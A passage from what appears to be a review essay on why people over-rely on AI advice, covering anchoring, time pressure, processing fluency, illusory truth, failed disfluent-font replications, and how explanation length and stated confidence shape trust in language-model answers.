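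Selective accessibility is an alternative explanation of anchoring. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, people imagine that it is about that long, which brings matching facts to mind, such as how far the United States stretches from north to south. Those facts are still the easiest to recall when they estimate the river's length. This requires no intention or effort, so the bias begins in System 1.

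Strack and Mussweiler tested the idea on 32 students, some of whom had to say whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, or than 25 metres. Half of the students then estimated the same dimension and half estimated a different one, such as its width. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same and only 0.24 when it changed. This counts against the explanation that the number alone influences people's answers, since it should then have affected estimates of width as well as height. However, each group had only about eight people.

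The two explanations differ on whether more thought would help someone who has been given a wrong answer by a machine. If she has adjusted too little, more time and effort should take her further from that answer. If the suggestion has shaped what she remembers, more thought may not help, because the evidence she recalls will be one-sided. A doctor who has just considered whether her patient strained a muscle may remember that he mentioned moving furniture and forget that his father died of a heart attack.

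### Do money and warnings help?

For a while, psychologists thought both explanations were right, but for different anchors. Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, distinguished anchors an experimenter supplies from anchors people generate themselves. As an example of a self-generated anchor, someone who does not know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work forwards. When participants described their thinking aloud, they mentioned adjusting only when they had generated the anchor themselves.

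Epley and Gilovich tested payments for accuracy and warnings about anchoring in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005). Both made people adjust further from anchors they had generated themselves, but payments did not help with anchors supplied to them. This suggested that people adjust deliberately from self-generated anchors, while supplied anchors affect them through selective recall. A machine's suggestion is a supplied anchor, so on this view a user who tries harder will still be influenced by it.

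Simmons and colleagues disagreed, arguing that the effect of payment depends on whether people know which way to adjust. Someone who estimates the number of hairs on a buffalo after considering the figure 500,000 might guess 520,000 without being confident that the answer is above 500,000. If offered money for accuracy, that person may well move back towards the anchor. By contrast, people who start from 1776 chose that year because they know Washington took office later. When Simmons and colleagues made sure that people knew the direction, payment increased adjustment from both supplied and self-chosen anchors.

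If they are right, effort can help people resist a machine's suggestion only when people know in which direction it is likely to be wrong. A driver who has learned that her navigation app underestimates how long rush-hour journeys take knows to add time. If she only suspected that the estimate was wrong, thinking harder could move her answer either way.

Later replications cast doubt on the older findings. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2022), in *Replicating Epley and Gilovich*, ran three replications with 653 people in total. Anchoring itself was robust, but warnings, mental load and Need for Cognition did not change its strength, whichever kind of anchor they used. The original warning experiment had only 48 participants. Norris (2019) repeated it with three samples of about 200 each and found no consistent benefit from the warning. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to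 replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of that theory's main results.

A dual-process explanation has the most difficulty with the failure to find an effect of mental load. If people use working memory to move away from an anchor, they should stay closer to it when they have to hold something else in mind. Lyell and colleagues also found no effect of load when students received faulty alerts while prescribing, although their load manipulation was weak. There is much stronger evidence that anchoring happens than that it happens because System 2 stops early.

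### Is it reasonable to stop early?

Even if people do adjust too little, they may have good reason to. Lieder and colleagues (2017) argue in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that adjusting takes time, so a sensible person stops when further accuracy is no longer worth the extra time. They call this "resource-rational", meaning it makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity.

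Suppose an estimator starts from an anchor 160 miles short of a river's true length, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. Suppose also that she values the time each adjustment takes as much as 15 miles of accuracy. The first three adjustments remove 80, 40 and 20 miles of error, so each is worth making. A fourth would remove only 10, so she should stop 20 miles short. If a deadline makes her time twice as valuable, she should stop after two adjustments, 40 miles short. Her error is always on the anchor's side, so it looks like a bias, even though she has made the best use of her time.

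Starting from the anchor can be reasonable too. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a thing costs more or less than $50 usually has a reason for choosing that figure, so it is a clue to the price. Lieder and colleagues show that a model built on these ideas reproduces ten findings about anchoring, including that payment affects people's estimates differently when the anchor is supplied than when they generate it themselves.

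A deadline should therefore make people stay closer to a machine's suggestion. A default-interventionist would expect the same, because a hurried person has less time to override the default. The two views differ on whether the person is making a mistake. On the resource-rational view, a nurse with thirty patients who adjusts a suggested dose only slightly may be using her time well, even if she is sometimes wrong as a result.

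Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment*, reported supporting experiments in which people relied on anchors more when they had more reason to answer quickly. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, question whether those experiments measured anchoring at all, because the procedure was so unlike a normal anchoring experiment. They found no effect of time pressure in any of their own four preregistered studies, with 898 people.

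In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was about half or twice the true length. Estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres higher after high anchors than after low ones. Some participants had two minutes for the whole list and the rest had no time limit. The hurried group worked about twice as fast but was not significantly more anchored. A flaw in this study is that the hurried group did not report feeling more time pressure than the others. In another study, 368 people saw an anchor that the researchers presented as a previous participant's answer, rather like advice. Those with a seven-second limit took about 4 seconds per answer and the others about 10, and the anchor again affected both groups about equally.

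Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02. Röseler and colleagues suggest that people may adjust back and forth instead of moving steadily away from the anchor, so extra time would not take them further from it. Adjustment may also finish within a second or so, too quickly for these time limits to interrupt, in which case it would hardly resemble slow, effortful deliberation.

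### How much weight does the AI get?

Most AI advice in experiments is a category, such as "pass" or "fail", and nobody can adjust part of the way from one to the other. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, therefore define anchoring on AI as giving its output too much weight. Their model describes a person choosing between two answers:

odds of "pass" = (data odds)^α × (AI odds)^β × (prior odds)^γ

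The prior odds are what the person believed before seeing anything about this case. The data odds measure how much more likely the facts of the case would be if "pass" were true than if "fail" were true. The AI odds measure the same thing for the AI's output. The person answers "pass" if the result is greater than 1. When all three exponents equal 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. It then describes someone who treats the facts and the AI's output as independent. Anchoring means that β is greater than 1. A γ greater than 1 means that the person clings to her prior belief, which Rastogi and colleagues identify with confirmation bias.

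Suppose a teacher has no prior view about whether a student will pass, so the prior odds are 1. The student's record is three times likelier for someone who fails, so the data odds are 1 to 3. The AI predicts a pass, and it is twice as likely to do so for students who pass as for students who fail, so the AI odds are 2 to 1. If α and γ are 1, the result depends on β:

| | Calculation | Odds of "pass" | Teacher's answer |
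|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1/3 × 2 × 1 | 2/3 | Fail (rejects the advice) |
| β = 2 | 1/3 × 2² × 1 | 4/3 | Pass (accepts the advice) |

The teacher changes her answer when β passes about 1.6. But a teacher who gives the AI the right weight would also reach odds of 4/3 if she believed the AI odds were 4 to 1. Someone watching her accept the advice cannot tell whether she gave too much weight to a weak signal or the right weight to a signal she thinks is strong.

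### Ten seconds or twenty-five

Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 people online to predict whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. Participants first practised on 15 students, learning the right answer and the AI's prediction after each one. They then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction in view. For eight of these, the researchers reversed a correct prediction, choosing cases that participants should have been able to judge for themselves. Each participant had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case in different parts of the experiment, and could not move on until the time was up.

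Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. On the other 28 cases they disagreed only about 10% of the time, however long they had, so extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree in general. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the rise over the 15 seconds runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

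This looks like the time effect that Röseler and colleagues failed to find, but it has a simpler explanation. Reading and combining ten facts takes time, so a participant with only 10 seconds might not have finished, and would then have had little to compare with the AI's prediction. No participant judged the students without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from being less influenced by the AI and how much from understanding the case better.

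Extra time also seems to have done little to help participants catch the AI's own mistakes. They saw 36 predictions, of which 21 (58.3%) were correct. Eight of the 15 wrong predictions were the reversed ones, and the other seven were the AI's own mistakes. Those seven were among the 28 cases where disagreement stayed near 10%. Rastogi and colleagues infer that participants knew no more than the AI about these cases. If so, thinking for longer would not have given them the knowledge they lacked.

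The larger problem is that participants had good reason to trust the AI. The researchers told them it was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it was. Suppose the AI is equally accurate for students who pass and students who fail. A prediction of "pass" then multiplies the odds of a pass by about 5.7 (85 ÷ 15) if the AI is 85% accurate, but by only about 1.4 at its real accuracy of 58.3%. If the facts favour "fail" by 3 to 1, a participant who believes the stated accuracy should follow the prediction, because the odds of a pass become about 1.9 to 1 (5.7 ÷ 3). At the real accuracy those odds are about 0.5 to 1 (1.4 ÷ 3), so a participant who knows it should reject the prediction.

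The trusting participant would have weighed the evidence perfectly, given what the researchers had told her, but a researcher who calculated β from the AI's real accuracy would get about 5 and conclude that she was enormously biased. Agreement with the AI therefore cannot prove bias unless the researcher also knows how accurate participants believed the AI to be.

### Giving more time where it should matter

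If time helps people resist wrong advice, it makes sense to give them more of it when the AI is likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with 479 people and 40 students. They trained the AI on seven facts and showed participants ten, so that participants had information the AI lacked. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per case. The other four groups saw its predictions.

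| Group | Correct on all cases | Correct when the AI was wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds per case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds if its confidence was low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Same timing, and told whether confidence was low or high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone was right in 60% of cases, so no group gained much from working with it. Extra time without an explanation barely helped. People who had 25 seconds for the difficult cases got 37.5% right, about the same as people who had 17.5 seconds. Participants without the AI also had 25 seconds and got 61.8% right. This comparison is better evidence of the AI's influence than anything in the first experiment, because it shows how people perform on the same cases without advice.

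This still does not show that participants gave the AI more weight than they had reason to, because the researchers had again told everyone that it was 85% accurate. Participants resisted wrong predictions more often when they learned that the AI's confidence was low, as people weighing the advice sensibly would. They still did much worse than people working alone. Anchoring could explain the remaining gap, but so could a belief that even a low-confidence prediction from such an accurate AI was probably right. The effect of the confidence label also can't be separated from that of the extra time, because no group had the label without the extra time.

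The timing policy also had a drawback. When people got extra time for low-confidence predictions without knowing why, they agreed less often with the high-confidence ones (84%, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random timing). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses made the AI seem worse than it was.

### Who answers first?

If a suggestion works as an anchor, it should have less influence on someone who has already formed a judgment. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people an AI's recommendation before and after they gave their own answer. Participants chose a medicine for each of a series of sick aliens by applying rules to its symptoms. One group saw the recommendation and a short explanation before answering. A second group answered first, then saw the recommendation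 and could change their answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth had a random mixture of all three arrangements.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, with a timer in alternate blocks. Introducing the timer changed how people used the AI, but removing it did not reverse the change. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with time pressure throughout or with none. Under pressure, people who saw the recommendation first were faster and over-relied on it more than people in the other arrangements. Without pressure, this difference did not appear.

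The result fits the prediction that a deadline strengthens the influence of a first answer, but anchoring may not be the reason. Working through the rules takes time, and someone in a hurry can skip that work by copying the recommendation. Someone who copies accepts the whole recommendation, which is closer to the doctor with the chest-pain patient than to the estate agent who moved halfway. In pilot studies, many participants told Swaroop and colleagues that they either ignored the AI or relied on it heavily. Participants' over-reliance in the first half of the session also predicted their over-reliance in the second. An average level of over-reliance can therefore come from one group that copies the AI and another that ignores it, with few people who only shift their answers towards its advice.

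Earlier experiments reviewed by Swaroop and colleagues had mixed results on whether it helps people to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people were more accurate when they answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this order reduced over-reliance. But a study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues raised the possibility that experts who have already worked out an answer pay less attention to the AI, including when it is right. A person's own first answer can also be an anchor, so changing the order may replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

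When people answer before seeing the advice, time pressure can also either raise or lower their reliance on it. Cao and colleagues, in that review, found that the effect depended on the task and on whether the pressure came before or after the advice. This makes sense if people stay near whichever answer they reached first, because a first answer made in a rush is easy to give up, and people rushed after the advice may not revise theirs.

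How a suggestion is displayed can matter even when the time limit stays the same. Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, had 32 people wear headsets and choose quickly among four targets in a two-floor building, with suggestions from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One display was a small map, and the other showed the targets in their real positions, as if the walls were transparent. The researchers expected the second display to save mental effort and help people question the AI, but it increased over-reliance. Some participants found the view hard to interpret or were misled about which targets were near, so it may not have saved them effort. They also described the suggestions as more convincing when they seemed to be part of the building.

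### Anchors and advice

The number on a wheel of fortune contains no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has is an error. But an AI's prediction usually contains some information, so ignoring it would also be an error. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins questions whether the term fits. He compares anchoring to pricing a four-bedroom house by starting from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and adding something for the extra room. That is a good method if the starting point is relevant.

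Röseler and colleagues note that people typically discount another person's estimate in favour of their own, and research on human advice suggests that they often give it too little weight. If the estate agent's software is more accurate than she is, moving only halfway from $300,000 to $400,000 may be under-reliance, even though it would count as a strong effect in an anchoring experiment.

Experimenters could separate anchoring from sensible use of advice by varying the machine's accuracy and telling people truthfully what it is. If people are using its output as evidence, they should follow it less as its accuracy falls, and not at all once they know its answers are random. Any influence the random answers still have is anchoring in the original sense. Skitka's students came close to the sensible pattern when choosing which aircraft engine to turn off, mostly following whichever source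 they knew to be more reliable. But they had the reliability figures in front of them and no other task.

People did worse in other studies, cited by Rastogi and colleagues. They relied on algorithms that the experimenters had described as inaccurate, and trusted others that were described as accurate but gave random predictions. Random predictions are no more informative than a wheel of fortune, but people who have been told that an algorithm is accurate have a reason to follow it, and their mistake is about its accuracy. People who follow an algorithm they know to be inaccurate have less justification, although even a poor algorithm can deserve some weight if its users know very little themselves.

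## When does fluent or confident wording make a wrong answer believable?

Most of the advice in the anchoring experiments was a number or a one-word verdict. A chatbot answers in full sentences, which are often just as clear and confident when the answer is wrong. Many researchers suspect that this wording makes mistakes harder to catch because of processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to read, recall or understand. They argue that an answer that is easy to understand feels right, and that people rarely check an answer that feels right.

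### The feeling of rightness

Default-interventionist theories have to explain what prompts people to deliberate, because nobody can examine every intuition. In 2009, the psychologist Valerie Thompson proposed that System 1 produces both an answer and a "Feeling of Rightness" about it (as described in Ackerman and Thompson, 2017). People keep the answer if the feeling is strong and think again if it is weak. The feeling depends largely on how quickly the answer comes to mind, with faster answers feeling more right.

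Thompson and two colleagues tested this in 2011 with a two-response procedure. Suppose a room contains 995 accountants and 5 actors, and one of them, picked at random, is lively and loves an audience. Is this person more likely to be an accountant or an actor? A participant gives the first answer that comes to mind and rates how right it feels. She then sees the problem again and takes as long as she likes to give a final answer. The researchers can also record how fast the first answer came, how long she spent rethinking it and whether she changed it.

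When an answer came to people quickly, it felt more right, and the more right it felt, the less they reconsidered it. The same pattern appeared when 104 people did a version of Wason's selection task, deciding about one card at a time. They chose the cards mentioned in the rule faster, felt surer of those choices and reconsidered them less. That would help to explain why so many people pick the 3 card without reconsidering it.

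However, these are correlations. Participants were not randomly assigned a strong or weak feeling, and an easy problem will produce a fast answer, a sure feeling and little need to rethink. The theory is also difficult to apply to chatbots because Thompson's participants came up with the answers themselves. Someone reading a chatbot's answer did not, so the speed of producing it cannot explain why it feels right to them. The theory extends to wording only if people also find a statement more believable when it is easy to take in.

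### Repeated statements

The best evidence that fluency makes false statements believable comes from the illusory truth effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, people read a list of true and false statements and rate how interesting each one is. Later they judge whether each statement in a longer list is true, and half of that list is statements they have already seen. They are more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before, even when it is false. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and that people take this ease as a sign of truth.

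Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repetition made people more likely to accept false statements even when they knew the facts. The study included falsehoods that contradict common knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Psychologists had long assumed that repetition has this effect only when people do not know the facts.

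Fazio and colleagues then compared two models of what people do. In one, a person searches her memory first and relies on ease only if she finds nothing. In the other, ease can settle the matter before she searches. Let *K* be the chance that she retrieves the relevant fact, *F* the chance that she relies on ease, and *G* the chance that she guesses "true" when she has nothing else to go on. The chance that she wrongly accepts a false statement is then

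knowledge first: (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]

ease first: *F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

Suppose she is very likely to know the fact (*K* = 0.9), guesses "true" half the time (*G* = 0.5), and relies on ease more often after repetition (*F* rises from 0.1 to 0.3).

| | New falsehood | Repeated falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Ease first | 14.5% | 33.5% |

Repetition hardly affects someone who knows the facts if she checks her knowledge before relying on how easy a statement is to process, but it more than doubles her mistakes if she relies on ease first. The ease-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better, which suggested that people can rely on ease before they consult what they know.

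*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion. The original knowledge-first model could not separate the effect of ease from guessing. A revised version did about as well as the ease-first model on seven existing datasets and better in two new experiments. In the first, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and wildly implausible ones. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 standard deviations on true statements, 0.25 on plausible falsehoods and 0.17 on implausible ones. In the second, 126 students saw either a helpful or an irrelevant fact before each statement. The helpful facts made them more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. Even the revised model did not fit these results well.

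Knowledge of a subject seems to give people some, but not complete, protection against wrong answers that are worded fluently or confidently. That is only moderately reassuring about chatbots, because users often ask about things they do not know.

Being reflective may not help much either. Warren (2019), in *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*, reports that people are prone to believing repeated false claims whatever their cognitive profile, but that behaving like a fact-checker helps. If people accepted these claims only because they were disinclined to deliberate, we would expect reflective people to do better. The benefit of fact-checking suggests instead that people need a prompt to consider whether a statement is true.

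### The hard-to-read font

If people deliberate less because a task feels easy, making it feel harder should prompt them to think more. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave the three-problem Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, half of whom read it in a hard-to-read font. Those students solved more of the problems. Alter and colleagues proposed that the students mistook the difficulty of reading the problems for difficulty in solving them, and so thought harder. In the same paper, they reported that people also relied less on mental shortcuts when they read poor lettering or furrowed their brows.

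The font experiment was cheap to run, surprising and easy to describe, and it became famous. Kahneman included it in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) later combined its results with those of 16 attempts to repeat it, 13 of them their own. Shane Frederick had devised the test used in the experiment.

| | Normal font | Hard-to-read font |
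|---|---|---|
| Original experiment (40 people) | 1.90 correct | 2.45 correct |
| All 17 experiments (7,367 people) | 1.43 correct | 1.42 correct |

Only the original experiment found a significant benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled difference runs from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, so any effect is probably tiny.

The original result seems to have been luck. It came entirely from the problem about machines and widgets, which 16 of the 20 students with the difficult font solved, compared with 4 of the 20 with the normal font. On the bat-and-ball problem, the students with the difficult font did slightly worse. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widgets problem. Meyer and colleagues calculate that if half of the normal-font group had solved it too, the overall difference would not have been statistically significant.

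Defenders of the finding replied that a difficult font helps only people who can benefit from further thought. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, 2013) gave this some support, having found an improvement among participants of high ability. But Meyer and colleagues found no such benefit among Yale students, or among people with high scores on an intelligence test. They also told some participants that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. Of 5,325 people, 2,145 could then solve all three problems, so they had the ability. Before the hint, these people had averaged 2.46 correct answers in the normal font and 2.45 in the difficult one.

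The difficult font slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, presumably in part because it took longer to read. People's pupils, which tend to widen during mental effort, did not widen more, and their confidence did not fall. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people might have spent the extra time justifying their first answer, as Wason and Evans's participants did, although the pupil result counts against this.

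Difficult fonts have shown little benefit on other tasks either. Alter and colleagues also found that a difficult font improved people's judgments of logical arguments, but Meyer and colleagues list one successful attempt to repeat that finding and four failures. A large replication project, Many Labs 2, later failed to repeat it as well. Meyer and colleagues thought that difficult fonts might still help people remember what they read. However, Xie, Zhou and Liu (2018), in *Null Effects of Perceptual Disfluency on Learning Outcomes*, combined the research on learning from text and found no benefit.

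The claim still appears as design advice. In *The study that just won't die*, Collins (2025) quotes a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends a harder-to-read font for an AI transcription tool, so that users will scrutinise the text and catch errors. By his count, the 2007 paper had 1,442 citations by November 2025, while the pooled analysis and Thompson's replication had fewer than 500 combined.

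### Two kinds of ease

The claim that hard-to-read text activates System 2 has failed its best-known test, but Thompson's theory does not depend on it. Thompson and colleagues distinguished how quickly an answer comes to mind from how easy the problem is to read. Speed predicted how right an answer felt, which in turn predicted how much people rethought it. Ease of reading did not affect how right an answer felt, how confident people were or, in most of their experiments, how accurate they were.

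Legibility is therefore a poor explanation of why people believe chatbots. Well-written sentences differ from legible type because they can also make an answer easier to understand. The font experiments also gave people a problem to solve, whereas chatbot users have to judge an answer they have been given. In that respect, they are more like people judging repeated statements, whose judgments are affected by repetition.

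Polished prose could also mislead readers without giving them a feeling of ease. When writing a professional-sounding text took expertise, readers had good reason to treat polish as evidence that the writer knew the subject. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that language models have broken this link by making polished text very easy to produce, so readers who still trust it fall into a "Fluency Trap". The argument draws on research on illusory truth, but readers could make the same mistake by reasoning deliberately from an outdated premise. Telling them that polished text now takes little effort should correct that premise, but it should help much less if the mistake comes from a feeling of ease.

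### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested what people infer from a language model's wording. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which measures its confidence, but users normally see only the text. In the experiments, 301 people read questions and a model's explanations of its answers, then estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The questions were either difficult multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects or short trivia. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old.

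When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also worse than the models' own confidence scores at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. A participant who knew how well these models usually did would have expected a higher score on these questions.

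The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing different wordings. The researchers had the models write short, medium and long explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

Although this result is often taken as evidence about fluency, participants more likely treated length as a sign of knowledge, perhaps because someone who can say a lot about a question usually knows something about it. A long explanation takes more effort to read than a short one, so if effort made people doubt an answer, added length should have lowered their confidence. Treating length as a sign of knowledge fits attribute substitution well, since participants would be judging thoroughness instead of correctness. It also fits a participant who thought carefully about the answer and had nothing better to go on.

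### "I'm not sure, but"

The same experiment had the model begin its explanations by expressing low, medium or high confidence. Participants were more confident in the answers when the explanations sounded more confident. When the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, participants judged the answers more accurately and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

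*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which opening an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. In the paper's own experiment, participants followed an AI's verdict 63% of the time when the AI reported high certainty and 47% when it reported low certainty. They judged only eight claims, though, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the claims.

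None of this shows that confident wording bypasses people's judgment. Between humans, the difference between "I'm sure" and "I think so" is informative, and a listener would be wrong to ignore it. The problem arises when a machine sounds sure whether or not it has reason to be. A user who believes it may be reasoning well from bad evidence, like Rastogi and colleagues' participants, who had been told that a poor AI was 85% accurate.

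As with anchoring, an experimenter could isolate the influence of tone by truthfully telling people that it is unrelated to accuracy. Another useful test would be to add mental load, which should make a confident tone harder to discount.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

Explanations are supposed to help people check an answer, and some do make checking easier. But people may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent. In an influential 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports a similar finding from Chenglei Si and colleagues in 2024, that people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong.

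In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants used a source document to judge whether AI-generated answers were correct. Those who also received an AI-written explanation accepted more answers, trusted the AI more and were worse at detecting its errors than those who had only the document. Yet they did not trust the explanation itself any more than other participants trusted the document. The paper suggests that participants may have accepted more answers first and then inferred that the AI must be accurate, in which case their trust would be partly a result of their reliance.

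Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to separate the helpful and harmful effects of explanations. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had tampered with the AI's input so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, participants abandoned a correct answer for a wrong recommendation about once in 12 cases.

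Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. In the researchers' statistical model, a greater sense of transparency was linked to wrong switches in three ways:

| Route from perceived transparency to wrong switches | Strength |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
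| Total | +0.173 |

The direct link is the benefit designers hope for, since people who understood the AI better gave up fewer correct answers. The indirect links through trust and responsibility more than cancel that benefit. Responsibility matters about as much as trust here, and it has little to do with wording or ease. Someone who feels that the decision belongs to the machine has less reason to check it.

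These figures concern how transparent the AI seemed, and explanations raised that only modestly (by 0.192). Multiplying 0.192 by the total of 0.173 gives about 0.03, so the model implies that adding explanations hardly changed the number of wrong switches. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making wrong switches was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. Participants also rated the AI after the task, so those who had followed it may have rated it more highly to make sense of their choices. Matschak and colleagues used dual-process theory to interpret their results, but acknowledge that they measured neither kind of thinking.

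### Do explanations stop people from checking?

Warren and colleagues came closer to measuring deliberation because they recorded whether people looked at the evidence. They gave 208 participants eight claims to fact-check, along with an AI's verdict on each and how certain the AI was. Participants could click to see two pieces of evidence on the same screen. One group received no explanation, another received an explanation of the verdict, and a third received an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or call for more research.

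| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Certainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened both pieces of evidence for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

Explanations clearly made people less likely to open all the evidence, as the fluency argument predicts, but did not significantly change how often people used a wrong verdict. Warren and colleagues suggest that an explanation, alone or with one piece of evidence, often gave people enough information to decide. Some participants said they spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations, which quoted or summarised the evidence. People who left some evidence unopened may therefore still have been thinking about the verdict.

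Warren and colleagues' study gave participants unusually good conditions for checking. In earlier experiments that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Warren and colleagues also told participants to decide whether the AI could be relied on, a question people tend not to ask when reading repeated statements. Even so, superficial signs of quality had some influence. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants judged the evidence more credible when it contained statistics.

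### Measuring ease itself

The experiments on AI advice varied length, tone or the presence of an explanation. None of these is the same as how easy an answer feels to process, and longer answers may even feel harder. Researchers who attribute their results to fluency usually infer this feeling of ease from the behavior it is supposed to explain.

*Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), an interview study of patients and doctors using AI for advice on type 2 diabetes, describes a "fluency illusion" in which good language suggests authority and leads people to act uncritically. One participant said the AI's advice "might sound professional" but could omit the context that makes an answer safe. That person had noticed the problem, so the remark is better evidence that people worry about the illusion than that they fall for it.

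*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports an experiment with about 400 people that varied whether a chatbot was warm and whether it tailored its answers to the user. Both changes made the answers easier to read, according to a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Yet neither the answers' readability nor their length predicted how much the chatbot persuaded people. This is only weak evidence against a strong effect of fluency, because readability depended so heavily on which version of the chatbot people used that the analysis could hardly separate the two, and the formula does not measure how easy a text feels to read.

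A better test would give people the same wrong answer in an easy-to-read version and an awkward one, with the same facts, length and stated confidence. It would ask some of them how easy the text felt to read, and record whether the others opened the evidence. If the proposed explanation is right, the easy version should feel more right, and people should check it less and accept it more often. If people accepted the easy version more often but checked it no less, that would suggest they were judging the machine's competence instead.

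## Does deliberation reliably correct a wrong intuition?

Deliberation helps people correct wrong intuitions, but less than popular accounts of System 1 and System 2 suggest. Psychologists have tested this on puzzles with known answers by comparing people's immediate answers with their answers after more thought. Most wrong first answers stayed wrong, and many people who ended up right had been right from the start. This matters for over-reliance because the usual explanation assumes that someone who stopped to think would probably have caught the machine's mistake.

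### What an override requires

The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, but it seems valid because its conclusion is true. The same reasoning would prove that cats, which also need water, are flowers.

To override the tempting answer, a person has to know that a true conclusion may not follow from its premises, and notice that this knowledge conflicts with her first answer. She also needs enough motivation to work on the problem, and enough mental capacity to set aside what she knows about roses while she checks the logic.

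Keith Stanovich argued in 2018 that these conditions depend on one another. He calls the necessary knowledge "mindware" and places people on a continuum by how well they have learned it, as Burič (2023) explains in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*. Someone who has never learned the relevant rule cannot notice a conflict, because nothing she knows contradicts her first answer. Someone who has learned it but rarely used it may not realise it applies. With more practice she notices the conflict but may fail to override her first answer, and with more still she overrides it easily. Eventually the rule becomes automatic, and System 1 produces the right answer by itself.

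Big Questions Online's *How Can Science Help Us Make Better Choices?* distinguishes the "processing problem" of people's tendency to save effort from the "content problem" of knowledge they never acquired. Advice to deliberate addresses only the processing problem.

People can also learn ideas that lead to harmful actions and resist criticism, which Stanovich calls "contaminated mindware." *A Taxonomy of Bias* cites a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, in which 44% of members believed in astrology. They presumably had the mental capacity to question astrology, but that was not enough to stop them believing in it.

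### Right at the first attempt

If deliberation produces the right answers to tricky problems, people who get them right should usually have been wrong at first. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this in *Fast logic?* with four experiments using the two-response procedure.

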